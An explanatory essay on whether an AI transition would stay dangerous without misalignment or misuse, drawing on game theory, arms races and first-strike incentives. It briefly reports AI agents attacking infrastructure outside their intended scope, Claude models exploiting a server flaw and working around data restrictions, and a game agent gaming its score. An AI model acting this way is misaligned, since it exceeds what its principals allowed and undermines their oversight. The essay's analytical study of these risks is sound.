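# Would an AI transition still be dangerous with no misalignment and no misuse?

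## What is the residual-risk test, and what is it for?

The residual-risk test is a thought experiment about how much danger of catastrophe AI would still pose if every AI system tried to do what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wanted, and nobody used AI to do harm. It is meant to show whether an AI catastrophe could happen without a system that acts against its principal or a person who means harm.

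"Residual-risk test" is a convenient label for a question that writers on AI risk have asked in various forms, usually because they doubt that well-behaved AI systems would be enough to make the AI transition safe. The transition is the period when AI systems take over much of the work and many of the decisions that humans now handle. "Aligned" and "malicious" each have several meanings, and the answer can depend on which one a writer intends.

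### The last step before a harm

Discussions of AI risk usually start from a short list of causes, including misalignment, misuse and accidents. In misalignment, a system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) recounts an example from a 2026 hacking incident involving the AI company OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In this account, AI agents went on attacking outside infrastructure after registering that nobody had intended them to. One agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and that its peers were doing it anyway. In misuse, the system follows the instructions of someone who means harm, such as a hacker who has it help attack critical infrastructure. An accident can happen without disobedience or malice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah,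 Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, describes a hypothetical AI agent that runs a power grid and causes a power cut by overloading a transmission line it doesn't know needs maintenance.

Older writing often did not distinguish misalignment from accident, since in both a system behaves in ways nobody intended. That left two categories of risk, accident and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in the chain of causes before a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that did something unexpected. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But the chain is often much longer, with earlier points at which the harm could have been prevented.

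Their example is the European railway system of 1914. Mobilising an army meant running trains on interlocking schedules, so a government could hardly mobilise partially or slowly, or change its mind halfway. A government that waited while its neighbour mobilised risked facing an army already in place. The trains worked as designed, and nobody had to misuse them. But on this reading, leaders who mostly thought they were defending their countries had to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions under uncertainty, and the result was a world war.

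Historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* presents A. J. P. Taylor's thesis that a mobilisation plan, once in motion, could not stop without unravelling, alongside the view that Europe's alliances brought on the war and the railways were only a catalyst. Mitchell (1992) claims more modestly in *The Great Train Race* that railways quickened the competition between France and Germany, whether or not they led directly to war. The National Interest's *The Great War* contrasts the view that the war was a ghastly accident with the older charge of German war guilt, which Fritz Fischer revived in a new form. Ham, in *War by train timetable*, describes a war that Europe's rulers had expected, rehearsed and planned in detail.

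These disagreements affect what the example can show. If some government wanted the war, 1914 looks much like misuse, with railways as the means. If the alliances were the main cause, the railways worsened a danger that the alliances had created. A working technology, used by people who meant no harm, caused much of the harm by itself only if something close to Taylor's reading is right. So the example makes the idea understandable, which is all Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it for, but it is not a clear historical instance.

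They sharpen the idea by asking what would happen if one agent had behaved differently. If the danger comes from a would-be bomber or a careless engineer, changing that person's behaviour removes much of it. A risk is structural if such a change would leave it about the same. The "structure" is the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. In July 1914, for example, a more patient general would still have faced a general across the border with a mobilisation timetable. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Shah and colleagues use nearly the same criterion, defining structural risks as harms that a change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented.

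The residual-risk test is more demanding than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent standard because it removes every misaligned system and every malicious user at once, rather than changing a single agent. Suppose that twenty companies each release poorly tested AI because the other nineteen are doing so. Restraining one company barely changes the danger, so the risk is structural by the one-agent standard. But if the harm would come from misaligned systems produced in the rush, then assuming that every system is aligned removes it, so the risk is structural but not residual.

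*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, goes further and treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. But it still makes sense to ask whether any risk would remain without misalignment and misuse, which is all the residual-risk test requires.

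### Risk sources and risk factors

A risk source is something that can lead to catastrophe without the other listed causes. A risk factor makes catastrophe from another source more likely or more severe. In *Risks from great power conflicts*, Tse (2018) compares a risk factor to tobacco, which kills by causing lung cancer and other diseases.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, the philosopher Toby Ord says a risk factor can be measured by how far the total risk of existential catastrophe would fall without it. (An existential catastrophe, for Ord, destroys humanity or its long-term potential.) He guesses that ruling out war between great powers for the next century would remove about a tenth of the total risk. He puts that total at one in six, so the reduction would be one in sixty, or a little under two percentage points. The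 shares for different factors need not add up to one, because removing either of two factors may remove some of the same risk. Something can also be both a direct risk and a risk factor. Ord gives climate change about a one in a thousand chance of causing existential catastrophe directly this century, and guesses that as a factor it contributes between 0.1% and 1%.

Ord's button measures how much a cause matters, but it does not distinguish a source from a factor. Two imaginary worlds show why. The percentages are made up and cover only the risk of catastrophe that AI adds.

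| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, misuse and structural pressures all present | 10% | 10% |
| Structural pressures removed | 6% | 6% |
| Misalignment and misuse removed | 0% | 4% |

Pressing Ord's button on structural pressures lowers the risk by four points in either world. In World A, competition only makes bad systems and bad people more dangerous, so it adds no danger once they are gone, whereas in World B it is dangerous by itself. The two worlds differ only in the bottom row, which is the residual-risk test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists race dynamics and coordination failures among its "risk amplifiers", which is how they would behave in World A. Structure would still matter if the bottom row were zero, since relieving the pressures in World A removes two-fifths of the danger.

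No experiment so far comes close to filling in that row. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues that used AI agents trained to follow the constitution, the set of written principles for the AI company Anthropic's Claude models. Organisations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents did, but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that neither this study nor others like it establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so some of the ethical problems may have come from the agents themselves rather than from their interaction. For now the case for or against a residue has to rely on arguments about mechanisms.

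### Coordination failure

Coordination failure is the usual candidate for a danger that requires neither misuse nor misalignment. It occurs when the parties end up with an outcome that all of them think is worse than one they could have reached by agreement. For example, suppose two states must each decide whether their weapons wait for human approval or act at machine speed. In the table below, higher numbers are better, and State A's number comes first.

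| | State B keeps human approval | State B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps human approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

State A does better by automating whether State B keeps human approval (4 rather than 3) or automates (2 rather than 1). State B faces the same payoffs, so both automate and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept human approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither state wishes the other harm for its own sake, and the weapons work exactly as their owners intend.

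Not every arms race has these payoffs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who expected the United States to take up autonomous weapons only "if it turns out our adversaries do" and the country was at a disadvantage. A state with that attitude would rather hold back as long as its rival does, so the 4 in the table should be below 3. Two such states would end up at 2, 2 only if each feared that the other would automate, and reliable news of the other's restraint would remove that fear. In the prisoner's dilemma the same news would not help, because each state does better by automating whatever the other does, so the states would need an enforceable agreement.

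Neither version shows by itself that any risk would survive the test. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published a formal model of an AI race in 2016. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarises it as showing that competition can lead development teams to skimp on safety. In that model, a coordination failure leads to an unsafe machine. If "unsafe" means misaligned, the test rules that machine out, and the race no longer has a way to cause disaster. For any risk to remain, the outcome in the bottom right-hand cell has to be catastrophic, or lead to catastrophe, while every system still serves its owner.

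### Which outcomes count, and why the answer matters

Three outcomes count as catastrophe here: human extinction, a war that ends civilisation with no chance of recovery, and permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose, for good, meaningful influence over what happens. They count whether they happen abruptly or build up through smaller, connected disruptions until they cross a critical threshold, a distinction Kasirzadeh (2024) draws in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Most coordination failures fall far short of catastrophe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's list of possible structural harms, for example, includes monopolies and the erosion of privacy, which a society can survive and perhaps reverse.

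Power concentration, in which a few people keep control and everyone else loses it, is a disputed case for two reasons. First, some humans would still be in charge, so someone who worries mainly about machines displacing humanity might not count it. Ord, in conversation with Andy Fitch, includes a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime among the outcomes that could destroy humanity's potential. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys a range of plausibly useful definitions, which suggests that where to draw the line is partly a matter of choice. Second, a person who uses AI to seize power over everyone else looks like a misuser, and the test already excludes misuse. That objection does not apply if power collects in a few hands without anyone plotting it.

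The answer determines whether it would be enough to align AI systems and keep people who mean harm from using them. If complete success at both would leave no risk, treaties and regulation to ease competition might still be needed, but only as a means to that success. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". If misuse were also under control by then, resuming development would be sensible if no other risk remained, but too early otherwise.

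*Against racing to AGI* (2025) takes the second view. It argues that AI poses several independent catastrophic risks and that aligning every frontier system would eliminate only one. Competition could still lead people to rely on AI a little more each year, until they had handed over control of their societies. If that is right, much of the remaining work falls outside the AI labs. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical plan partly because these risks often call for new norms or institutions, which are much harder for an AI developer to supply than a safer model.

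## What exactly is taken out of the world, and what is left in?

The choice of definitions alone can settle the residual-risk test. If an AI system counts as aligned only when things turn out well, a world of aligned systems has no AI catastrophes by definition. If any system that carries out orders counts as aligned, plenty of danger remains, but some of it is what alignment researchers were already worried about.

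Common definitions allow both answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a misaligned system as one that tends to act against the intentions of "developers, users, specific communities, or society as a whole", depending on the context. A trading system that makes money for its bank as the bank intends, but destabilises the market in the process, is aligned with its user and misaligned with society. Whether a resulting crash counts as a danger that remains without misalignment or misuse depends on whose intentions are used to define alignment.

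Großmann warns that if people treat a harmful outcome as proof of misalignment, then misalignment can explain any disaster, because someone can always call the harm unintended afterwards. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. That system was aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later severely harmed society, anyone judging by consequences would have to relabel the system as misaligned, and it is unclear how long they should wait before judging. Großmann would fix the target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known when they acted. The definitions below do this by depending on what a system was trying to do and what it told its principal, not on the outcome.

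### Three readings of "aligned"

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists things an AI system could be aligned with, including literal instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and moral values. In the least demanding sense, a system is aligned if it follows its principal's instructions. Gabriel illustrates the danger of this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. In a real case, an AI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to get a high score by going in circles and never finished the race.

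An AI that only follows its instructions may still be misaligned. *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay, grants that OpenAI's system was in some sense "only doing what it was told", since its instructions presumably didn't mention hacking other companies for the answers. But the same is true of the best-known imaginary case of misalignment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible that converts the whole world into paperclips. In September 2026, Anthropic similarly judged that Claude models had taken misaligned actions in real incidents during cybersecurity exercises, although the models had kept to the exercises they were given and in some cases had tried to stop the task. A catastrophe caused by merely obedient systems could therefore be an ordinary alignment failure, which wouldn't show that any risk remains once AI is aligned.

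Under the ideal reading, at the other extreme, every system serves humanity's considered interests, whoever owns it. This assumption alone removes most of the risk. In the earlier example, two states had to choose between keeping human approval for their weapons and automating them, and each did better for itself by automating, whatever the other did. Now suppose each state leaves the choice to a system that adds up both states' payoffs, treating them as comparable. If State B keeps human approval, the total is 6 if State A also keeps it and 5 if State A automates. If State B automates, the totals are 5 and 4. Keeping human approval gives the higher total either way, so the race never starts, even without a treaty. Some danger would remain, because the systems could misjudge humanity's interests or people could overrule them.

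From here on, this report uses a working version that lies between these two. The system serves its own principal, including what the principal would want if informed, and is honest about the consequences it foresees. Serving what someone would want if they were rational and informed is close to another item on Gabriel's list, and it is enough to save Midas, since an informed Midas wouldn't have wanted golden food. But it doesn't make the principal a good person. Gabriel points to David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including ends that harm others. The working version therefore leaves conflicts of interest in place, and a state that still wants to outdo its rival after hearing all the facts will have a system that helps it do so.

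Without the honesty requirement, a system could act on its own guess about what an informed principal would want and tell nobody. Suppose a firm asks its system to cut costs, and the system foresees that the cheapest plan will permanently tie the firm to one supplier. Under the working definition, it has to tell the directors. If they go ahead anyway, the system carries out the plan, and the resulting dependence isn't a case of misalignment. But if the system foresees the dependence and doesn't tell them, it is misaligned, even if the directors are delighted with the savings.

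All this concerns one system and one principal at a time, so researchers call it one-to-one or "single-single" alignment. It guarantees nothing about how systems behave in groups. Großmann cites De Marzo and colleagues (2026), who count an agent as aligned when it follows its own default position, and who found that conformity can drive a whole population of such agents towards the opposite position. Großmann argues that requiring groups to be aligned as well would only move the problem up a level, to the groups' dealings with people and institutions. That requirement would also assume away the failures that the residual-risk test is meant to find.

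### The case against intent alignment as a goal

The working version is a form of intent alignment, meaning that a system tries to do what its principal wants. Some people concerned about catastrophic risk think this is the wrong goal. Much technical work pursues intent alignment on the assumption, often unstated, that it will later help to align AI with society as a whole. The critics reply that it would help only if everyone with access to such systems wanted roughly the same things, which is very unlikely. In their view, people with powerful systems would gain a compounding advantage over everyone else. They would then have a reason to obstruct any AI aligned with society as a whole, because it would reduce their power. Solving intent alignment first might therefore make the world more dangerous. The critics would rather build systems that incorporate society's values, as democratic processes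 settle and update them.

This argument doesn't justify building the ideal reading into the test. It relies on the claim that well-served principals with clashing aims are dangerous, which is one of the things being tested. Assuming that every system serves society would also hide the problem the critics point to.

Their alternative also has difficulties. Großmann cites Eckersley (2018), who used impossibility results from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, to show that no single objective can meet every reasonable demand. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but thinks the problem then becomes how to define a fair process. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats it as an open question whether developers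 should consider anyone besides the user, but notes that models trained to satisfy users can harm society, just as the pursuit of "engagement" has helped misinformation spread. The alternative also faces a commercial obstacle, because a company has more reason to buy a system that serves the company than one that might side with the public against it. If so, a world of intent-aligned systems is more likely, and more useful to examine.

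### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

Whether every system is aligned may not be a yes-or-no question. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano disagreed about this in an online discussion of Critch's stories about automated companies. In the stories, for example, an automated chief executive meets its board less and less often.

Critch prefers to treat alignment as a quantity. He expects research to raise it but never to guarantee perfection, and he thinks it very unsafe to treat a number close to 1 as exactly 1. Any power of 1 is still 1, but 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is nearly zero, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

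That is a chance of survival only if 0.9999 is the chance that a single decision goes well, the million decisions fail independently, and any one failure is fatal. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. At that rate, a million decisions would produce about 100 failures on average, and if only one failure in 10,000 were fatal, the chance of getting through all million would be about 99%. Independence is doubtful too, since copies of one model share its flaws. In the extreme case, where the decisions either all fail together or all succeed, there is a 99.99% chance of no failure and a 0.01% chance that everything fails at once. Großmann still gives some reasons to worry about rare failures. Systems that copy themselves can spread a single failure widely, and competition may favour behaviour that improves performance at the expense of alignment.

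For the residual-risk test, though, the arithmetic is relevant to how hard it would be to create a world of aligned systems, but not to how dangerous that world would be. If the one bad decision in 10,000 is one where the system stops trying to do what its principal wants, any disaster it causes is due to misalignment, which the test excludes.

Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, and thought it too messy to capture in a single number. But he argued that the systems in Critch's stories aren't close to aligned, because they know they could do much better for their principals and don't care. To him, an assistant that keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting further from what the owner really wants is a central example of misalignment. He thought the stories are risky exactly to the extent that their systems are misaligned, though he conceded that an aligned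 system isn't automatically good at bargaining.

Critch answered that the owners themselves accept the drift. Close supervision slows a company down, so each board loosens it while wishing that all the other boards would stop doing the same. Another participant suspected that the underlying disagreement between Critch and Christiano was about how hard it is to fix such a system. If a small team could fix it in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, but if the fix took much of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

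The working version adopts neither view in general, because whether a loss of control counts depends on what the system disclosed. If the system told its principal that looser supervision would mean losing control, and the principal chose it anyway, the loss is one of the dangers that remain without misalignment or misuse. If the system foresaw the loss and said nothing, Christiano is right, and the case is excluded as misalignment.

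No current model meets the supposition of no misalignment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data. The real-world impact was minimal.

### Intent and competence

The supposition makes AI systems fully aligned but no more capable. Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the usual reference for this distinction, calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, and compares it to a human assistant who is trying their hardest. Such an assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect, or fail to realise that the operator would mind the side effect. If the assistant buys apples because it thinks the operator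 likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour. More knowledge would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. A well-meaning assistant might have asked first, but it can also misjudge when a question is worth the interruption.

Christiano calls this definition extremely imprecise. It isn't clear what it means for a machine to "try", and developers can't simply infer a system's motives from its training objective. He points out that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that fitness is what humans want.

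Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show how lethal an error can be even without bad intent. The plane had an automatic system, MCAS, that lowered the nose when the plane seemed to be tilted up too far. On both flights, faulty sensors indicated a dangerous tilt, MCAS forced the nose down, and the pilots, who hadn't been properly trained to stop it, could not recover. More than 300 people died. The example is imperfect because MCAS was simple control software with no real motives, and the plane as a whole, sensors included, didn't do what Boeing wanted. But a far more capable system could go wrong in the same way, by responding correctly to a false picture of the world.

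Some people prefer to call a system aligned with a person only if the person won't regret having used it. MCAS failed that standard. But it mixes motives with skill and luck, and using it would exclude from the test every catastrophe that the principals lived to regret.

The working version therefore leaves in all errors except building an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, which Christiano lists as a possible error. The test excludes this error by supposing that every system is aligned, including those that other AI systems build.

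It still matters how bad the errors are. If AI systems are incompetent enough, it is easy to write a scenario that ends in catastrophe. Such a blunder would be neither misalignment nor misuse, so strictly speaking it would count as part of the danger that remains without them. But we would learn little from it about competition or coordination, and better engineering might prevent it without any treaty. When a scenario relies on error, it is useful to ask how bad the error has to be and whether the pressures on people make it more likely.

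### What counts as malice

"Malicious" is as vague as "aligned", and lawyers have largely abandoned it. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, grades states of mind by four defined terms. According to the casebook page *MPC culpability definitions*, the aim was to get legislatures to drop words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning. A reader commenting on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* recommends a similar legal scale for thinking about AI risk, with accident as the lowest level.

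| Rung | State of mind | Term in the Code | Does the working version leave it in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Aims at the harm | Purposely | No, except when the motive is fear |
| Known side effect | Aims at something else, but knows the harm is practically certain | Knowingly | Yes |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Recklessly | Yes |
| Negligence | Should have noticed such a risk, but didn't | Negligently | Yes |
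| Accident | Had no way of foreseeing the harm | None | Yes |

Real events don't always fit into one category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives the example of a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. According to the post, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car seem overly cautious compared with competitors' vehicles. The post classed the crash partly as an accident. A commenter objected that the engineers must have realised the car would be less safe and had put looking good first, which would make it recklessness or something close to it.

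The working version of the question excludes only intended harm. It could also exclude recklessness and harm that people foresee as a side effect, but many accounts of structural risk depend on these. In those accounts, people see the danger and carry on because stopping alone would hurt them a lot and change little. Excluding such people would leave little of the question to answer.

Three cases show where the line falls. The easiest is a firm that knowingly pollutes. It wants to sell its product and would gladly do so cleanly at the same price, so the harm is a known side effect and the firm stays in the world. But under the *Model Penal Code*, acting knowingly is normally enough to make an offence wilful, and someone who counts knowingly risking a catastrophe for profit as malice will leave fewer dangers in.

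The hypothetical excludes a ruler who uses AI to take power, even one who sincerely believes it is for the best. Such a ruler is trying to take control away from everybody else, and permanent disempowerment is one of the catastrophes at issue. Under the Model Penal Code, acting purposely depends on a person's "conscious object", whether or not the person thinks that object is good.

The frightened state that strikes first is the hard case. It would much rather have peace, but it believes that an attack is coming and that waiting would be worse. Under the Code's wording, it acts purposely, because its object is to destroy the other side's forces, and a purpose generally counts even when it is conditional. But if the test removed everyone who deliberately does harm, it would remove nearly every war, including wars that neither side wanted. That would settle by definition whether such a war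 could happen, just as the ideal reading settles the arms race.

So the working version departs from the law here. An actor that aims at harm stays in if it would drop the plan once it was sure that nobody threatened it. A state that attacks only out of fear therefore stays in, while a ruler who would want power even among harmless rivals is taken out. A ruler who seizes power only because a rival is about to do so also stays in, which may seem too generous. This exception is a choice, and anyone who rejects it would count wars of fear as misuse.

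The honesty of the AI systems also changes how culpable people are. A negligent person fails to notice a risk that they should have noticed. If their system detects the risk and warns them, and they go ahead anyway, they are instead reckless, or act knowingly if the harm is practically certain. A world that fits the working version would therefore have less negligence than the present one. Any catastrophe would have to come mainly from dangers that the systems missed or that people had been told about and accepted.

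### Danger that would exist without AI

Some catastrophes, such as a ruinous nuclear war, could happen without AI. Only the risk that AI adds to them should count among the dangers that remain once misalignment and misuse are taken out.

AI can add to such a risk without being the immediate cause of harm. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives the example of better data collection that lets states find each other's hidden nuclear launch sites. A state that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack can no longer count on retaliating, and the threat of retaliation deters such an attack. This can happen without anyone being malicious or incompetent.

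Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war this century is 3% without AI and 5% with AI systems that fit the working version. The residue from this route is two percentage points. But AI might also prevent wars, for example by catching false alarms. If that removed two points while the exposed launch sites added two, the total would stay at 3%. AI would then not make nuclear war more likely overall, although it would have helped to cause some of the wars that might happen. The net figure is relevant to whether AI makes the world more dangerous, but the two points AI adds still matter for deciding whether structural pressures are a source of AI catastrophe, even when its benefits elsewhere cancel them out.

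If the test removes malicious people from the world with AI, it also has to remove them from the world without AI. Otherwise AI would get credit for the absence of tyrants and terrorists, and the remaining danger would look smaller than it is.

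## Could states that want no war still fight a catastrophic one?

War does great harm to both sides, so it is odd that states that dislike it ever fight. The two governments could have agreed beforehand to whatever settlement the fighting leads to, and avoided the death and destruction. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, starts from this puzzle and offers explanations that don't require anyone to be malicious or stupid.

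Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. State A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would do each side damage worth 15. A can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from war, and B can expect 40 − 15 = 25. Any division that gives A between 45 and 75 is better for both than fighting. Fearon offered three reasons why they might fail to agree on one: each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, nobody can make their promises binding, or they can't divide what they are disputing.

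### Why states miss a bargain that both would prefer

Private information can prevent two states from agreeing on a deal. If A believes it has an 80% chance of winning, it expects 65 from war and will refuse anything less. If B puts A's chances at only 40%, B expects 45 and won't let A have more than 55. No division satisfies both. They can't settle the disagreement just by telling each other what they know, because each side gains by seeming stronger than it is. Some strengths also disappear when a state reveals them. If a state proves it can break into its rival's air-defence network, the rival learns which vulnerability to fix.

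AI could make this worse, because software is harder to count from a satellite than tanks, and it can improve within months. It could also help, since better analysis of intelligence might bring the two estimates closer together. But the working version only requires a system to be honest with its own principal, so a state's AI has to give its leaders the real odds but may still help them bluff the other side. Two governments could therefore go on guessing about each other even if each one's AI is perfectly honest with it.

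Promises fail for a different reason, which is that nothing holds a state to them once it becomes stronger. Suppose everyone agrees that A has a 60% chance of winning a war today and will have a 90% chance next year. A could then demand at least 75, leaving B with at most 25 and possibly nothing, whereas B can expect 25 by fighting now. A would gladly promise to stick to a moderate division, since it wants to avoid a war too, but B couldn't rely on that promise. So B has a reason to fight now, even if A has no hostile plans.

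Fast AI progress could cause this kind of shift. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a forum post, lists commitment problems, private information and irrational decisions among the ways that powerful AI could upset the present nuclear balance. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues under which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Fujimoto and Benz present it as a form of deterrence, like the threat of nuclear retaliation, but it is also a plan to act before the balance shifts, as B is tempted to do.

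Treaties can make promises more believable if each side can check that the other is complying. Fujimoto and Benz cite the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. There is no equivalent test for AI yet. Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks can't produce evidence of what a network is doing that all experts would accept. Even nuclear arms control is in poor shape, since New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

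The third obstacle is a prize that nobody can split, such as a throne. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because states can usually take turns or compensate each other with something else. The benefits of the first superintelligent AI would be easy to share, though command of it might resemble a throne if whoever held it could dictate terms to everyone else. The hard part would be trusting whoever controlled the AI to keep sharing the benefits, which is the commitment problem again.

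### When waiting becomes dangerous

Fearon treated the advantage of striking first as a commitment problem too. Two states might both want to promise never to attack first, but neither can prove that it will keep its word in a crisis. Nuclear powers have dealt with this mainly by hiding some of their weapons in submarines or on mobile launchers, so that they could retaliate after a first strike.

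AI could undermine this, as in the earlier case of exposed launch sites. An invented example shows why that matters even if neither state wants war. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **This side waits** | 0 | −100 |
| **This side strikes** | −20 | −60 |

Peace is worth 0, the best outcome in the table. Even a successful first strike is worth −20, because a few enemy missiles survive and the attacker has to live with what it has done. Let *p* be the probability that the other side is about to strike. Waiting has an expected value of −100*p*. Striking has an expected value of −20(1 − *p*) − 60*p*, or −20 − 40*p*. Striking is better when 60*p* is greater than 20, so a state does better to attack once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above one in three.

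Suppose AI then finds most of the hidden missiles, and the attacker's loss from a successful first strike falls from 20 to 5. Striking now has an expected value of −5 − 55*p*, which is better than waiting once *p* is above one in nine. Attacking now makes sense at a much lower level of fear, even though neither state has become more aggressive.

With perfectly hidden forces, it wouldn't matter who attacked first. If every outcome other than peace meant a loss of 60, striking would never be better than waiting, and would be equally good only if the other side were certain to attack.

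This differs from the arms race described earlier, in which each state did better by automating its weapons whatever its rival did. Here, a state that is sure its rival will wait also wants to wait, because 0 is better than −20 or −5. If it is sure its rival will strike, it wants to strike too, because −60 is better than −100. If both wait or both strike, the result is an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. The same preferences could therefore lead the states to stay at peace indefinitely or to destroy each other.

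Each state's fear can also add to the other's. Suppose each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will attack because of a false alarm. That is below the threshold of one in nine (about 11.1%), so both should wait. But each must also consider whether the other is frightened enough to attack deliberately. If it puts the chance of that at 7% when there is no false alarm, the total chance of an attack is 5% plus 7% of the remaining 95%, or about 11.7%, so it should strike. Under the old threshold of one in three, 11.7% would be far too low to justify a strike.

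The danger therefore grows if the threshold falls or the perceived chance of an attack rises. An article in War on the Rocks, an outlet on defence and strategy, deals mostly with the perceived chance. It applies the economist Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear crises to AI, and warns that faster decisions, vulnerable networks, disinformation and a smaller role for humans could make crises more random. For example, a fast exchange of automated cyberattacks might spread to the computers that control nuclear weapons, and the victim could mistake this for preparation for a first strike.

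AI could also make war less likely. Better early-warning systems would mean fewer false alarms, and better decision support could give leaders more time to think. AI might help submarines hide as well as help find them. An attacker would also have to find nearly all of the other side's weapons, since one surviving submarine can destroy many cities. So the example shows that better tracking could cause a war nobody wants, but whether tracking will get that good is a technical question outside the scope of game theory.

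### If many groups command a powerful AI

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) makes a broader, five-step argument about what happens after people solve alignment. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans.

1. The first AGIs will probably follow orders. The people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's, and an AGI that follows instructions is probably easier to build than one with good values.
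2. Whoever has the first AGI probably won't stop others from building their own. If AI progress is fairly gradual, this would take sabotage followed by elaborate monitoring. It might fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge may not have the nerve to try.
3. AGIs therefore spread to more and more groups, and they soon become able to improve themselves.
4. The first group to attack probably wins. It could have its AGI hide, build robot factories underground or even away from Earth, and keep improving until it has a weapon that works.
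5. Somebody does attack, and the result is human extinction or a permanent dystopia.

Nothing in the first three steps requires malice. Liking power and preferring one's own values is ordinary self-interest, which the working version allows. The fourth step is a claim about technology. According to Eli Tyre, whom Herd cites, it depends on some form of attack favouring the attacker or the more intelligent side, and on someone being able to prepare that attack cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds this plausible because people who want to attack will look for whichever method meets those conditions. But defenders with AGIs of their own would be looking for such methods too, and Herd doesn't show that they would fail.

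The fifth step introduces a vicious actor. In Herd's summary, disaster is possible if "vicious humans order their AGI to attack first" while better people hope for peace. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one is vicious. If each group had a 1% chance of being willing to attack without provocation, the chance that at least one would do so is about 9% with nine groups and 63% with a hundred. This is a serious worry, but it concerns misuse, so the residual-risk test excludes it.

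Herd also describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, played only once. That description already assumes the vicious actor, because in a prisoner's dilemma a player does better by attacking a peaceful rival than by living in peace with it. This is true only of someone who would rather rule than be safe. The first-strike table better fits groups that would rather be safe.

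A version of the argument holds even if no group is vicious. Suppose each group has the payoffs from the second first-strike example, so it should attack if the chance that anyone else will attack exceeds one in nine, or about 11.1%. Suppose also that one attacker could disable all the others at once. If each rival seems only 2% likely to attack, the chance that at least one will is 9.6% with five rivals and 11.4% with six. Adding the sixth rival therefore makes attacking the better choice, even though no group has become more hostile.

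People could still fear an attack in a world without malicious people, because they wouldn't know that no one was malicious. In Herd's scenario they would also find it very hard to reassure each other, because an attack begins in hiding and a group with no secret factory can't easily prove that it has none.

One commenter objected that the second and fourth steps contradict each other. If the first attack wins, the attacker has stopped everyone else, so doing that can't have been so hard. If it is too hard, even a successful attacker couldn't prevent someone from building a new AI and displacing the attacker. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult, and that decent people would put off a bloody one, perhaps until it had become bloodier still, while the worst people wouldn't. This reply depends on some people being vicious. If nobody is, everyone's reluctance to shed blood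 is a reason to expect peace, at least until fear outweighs it.

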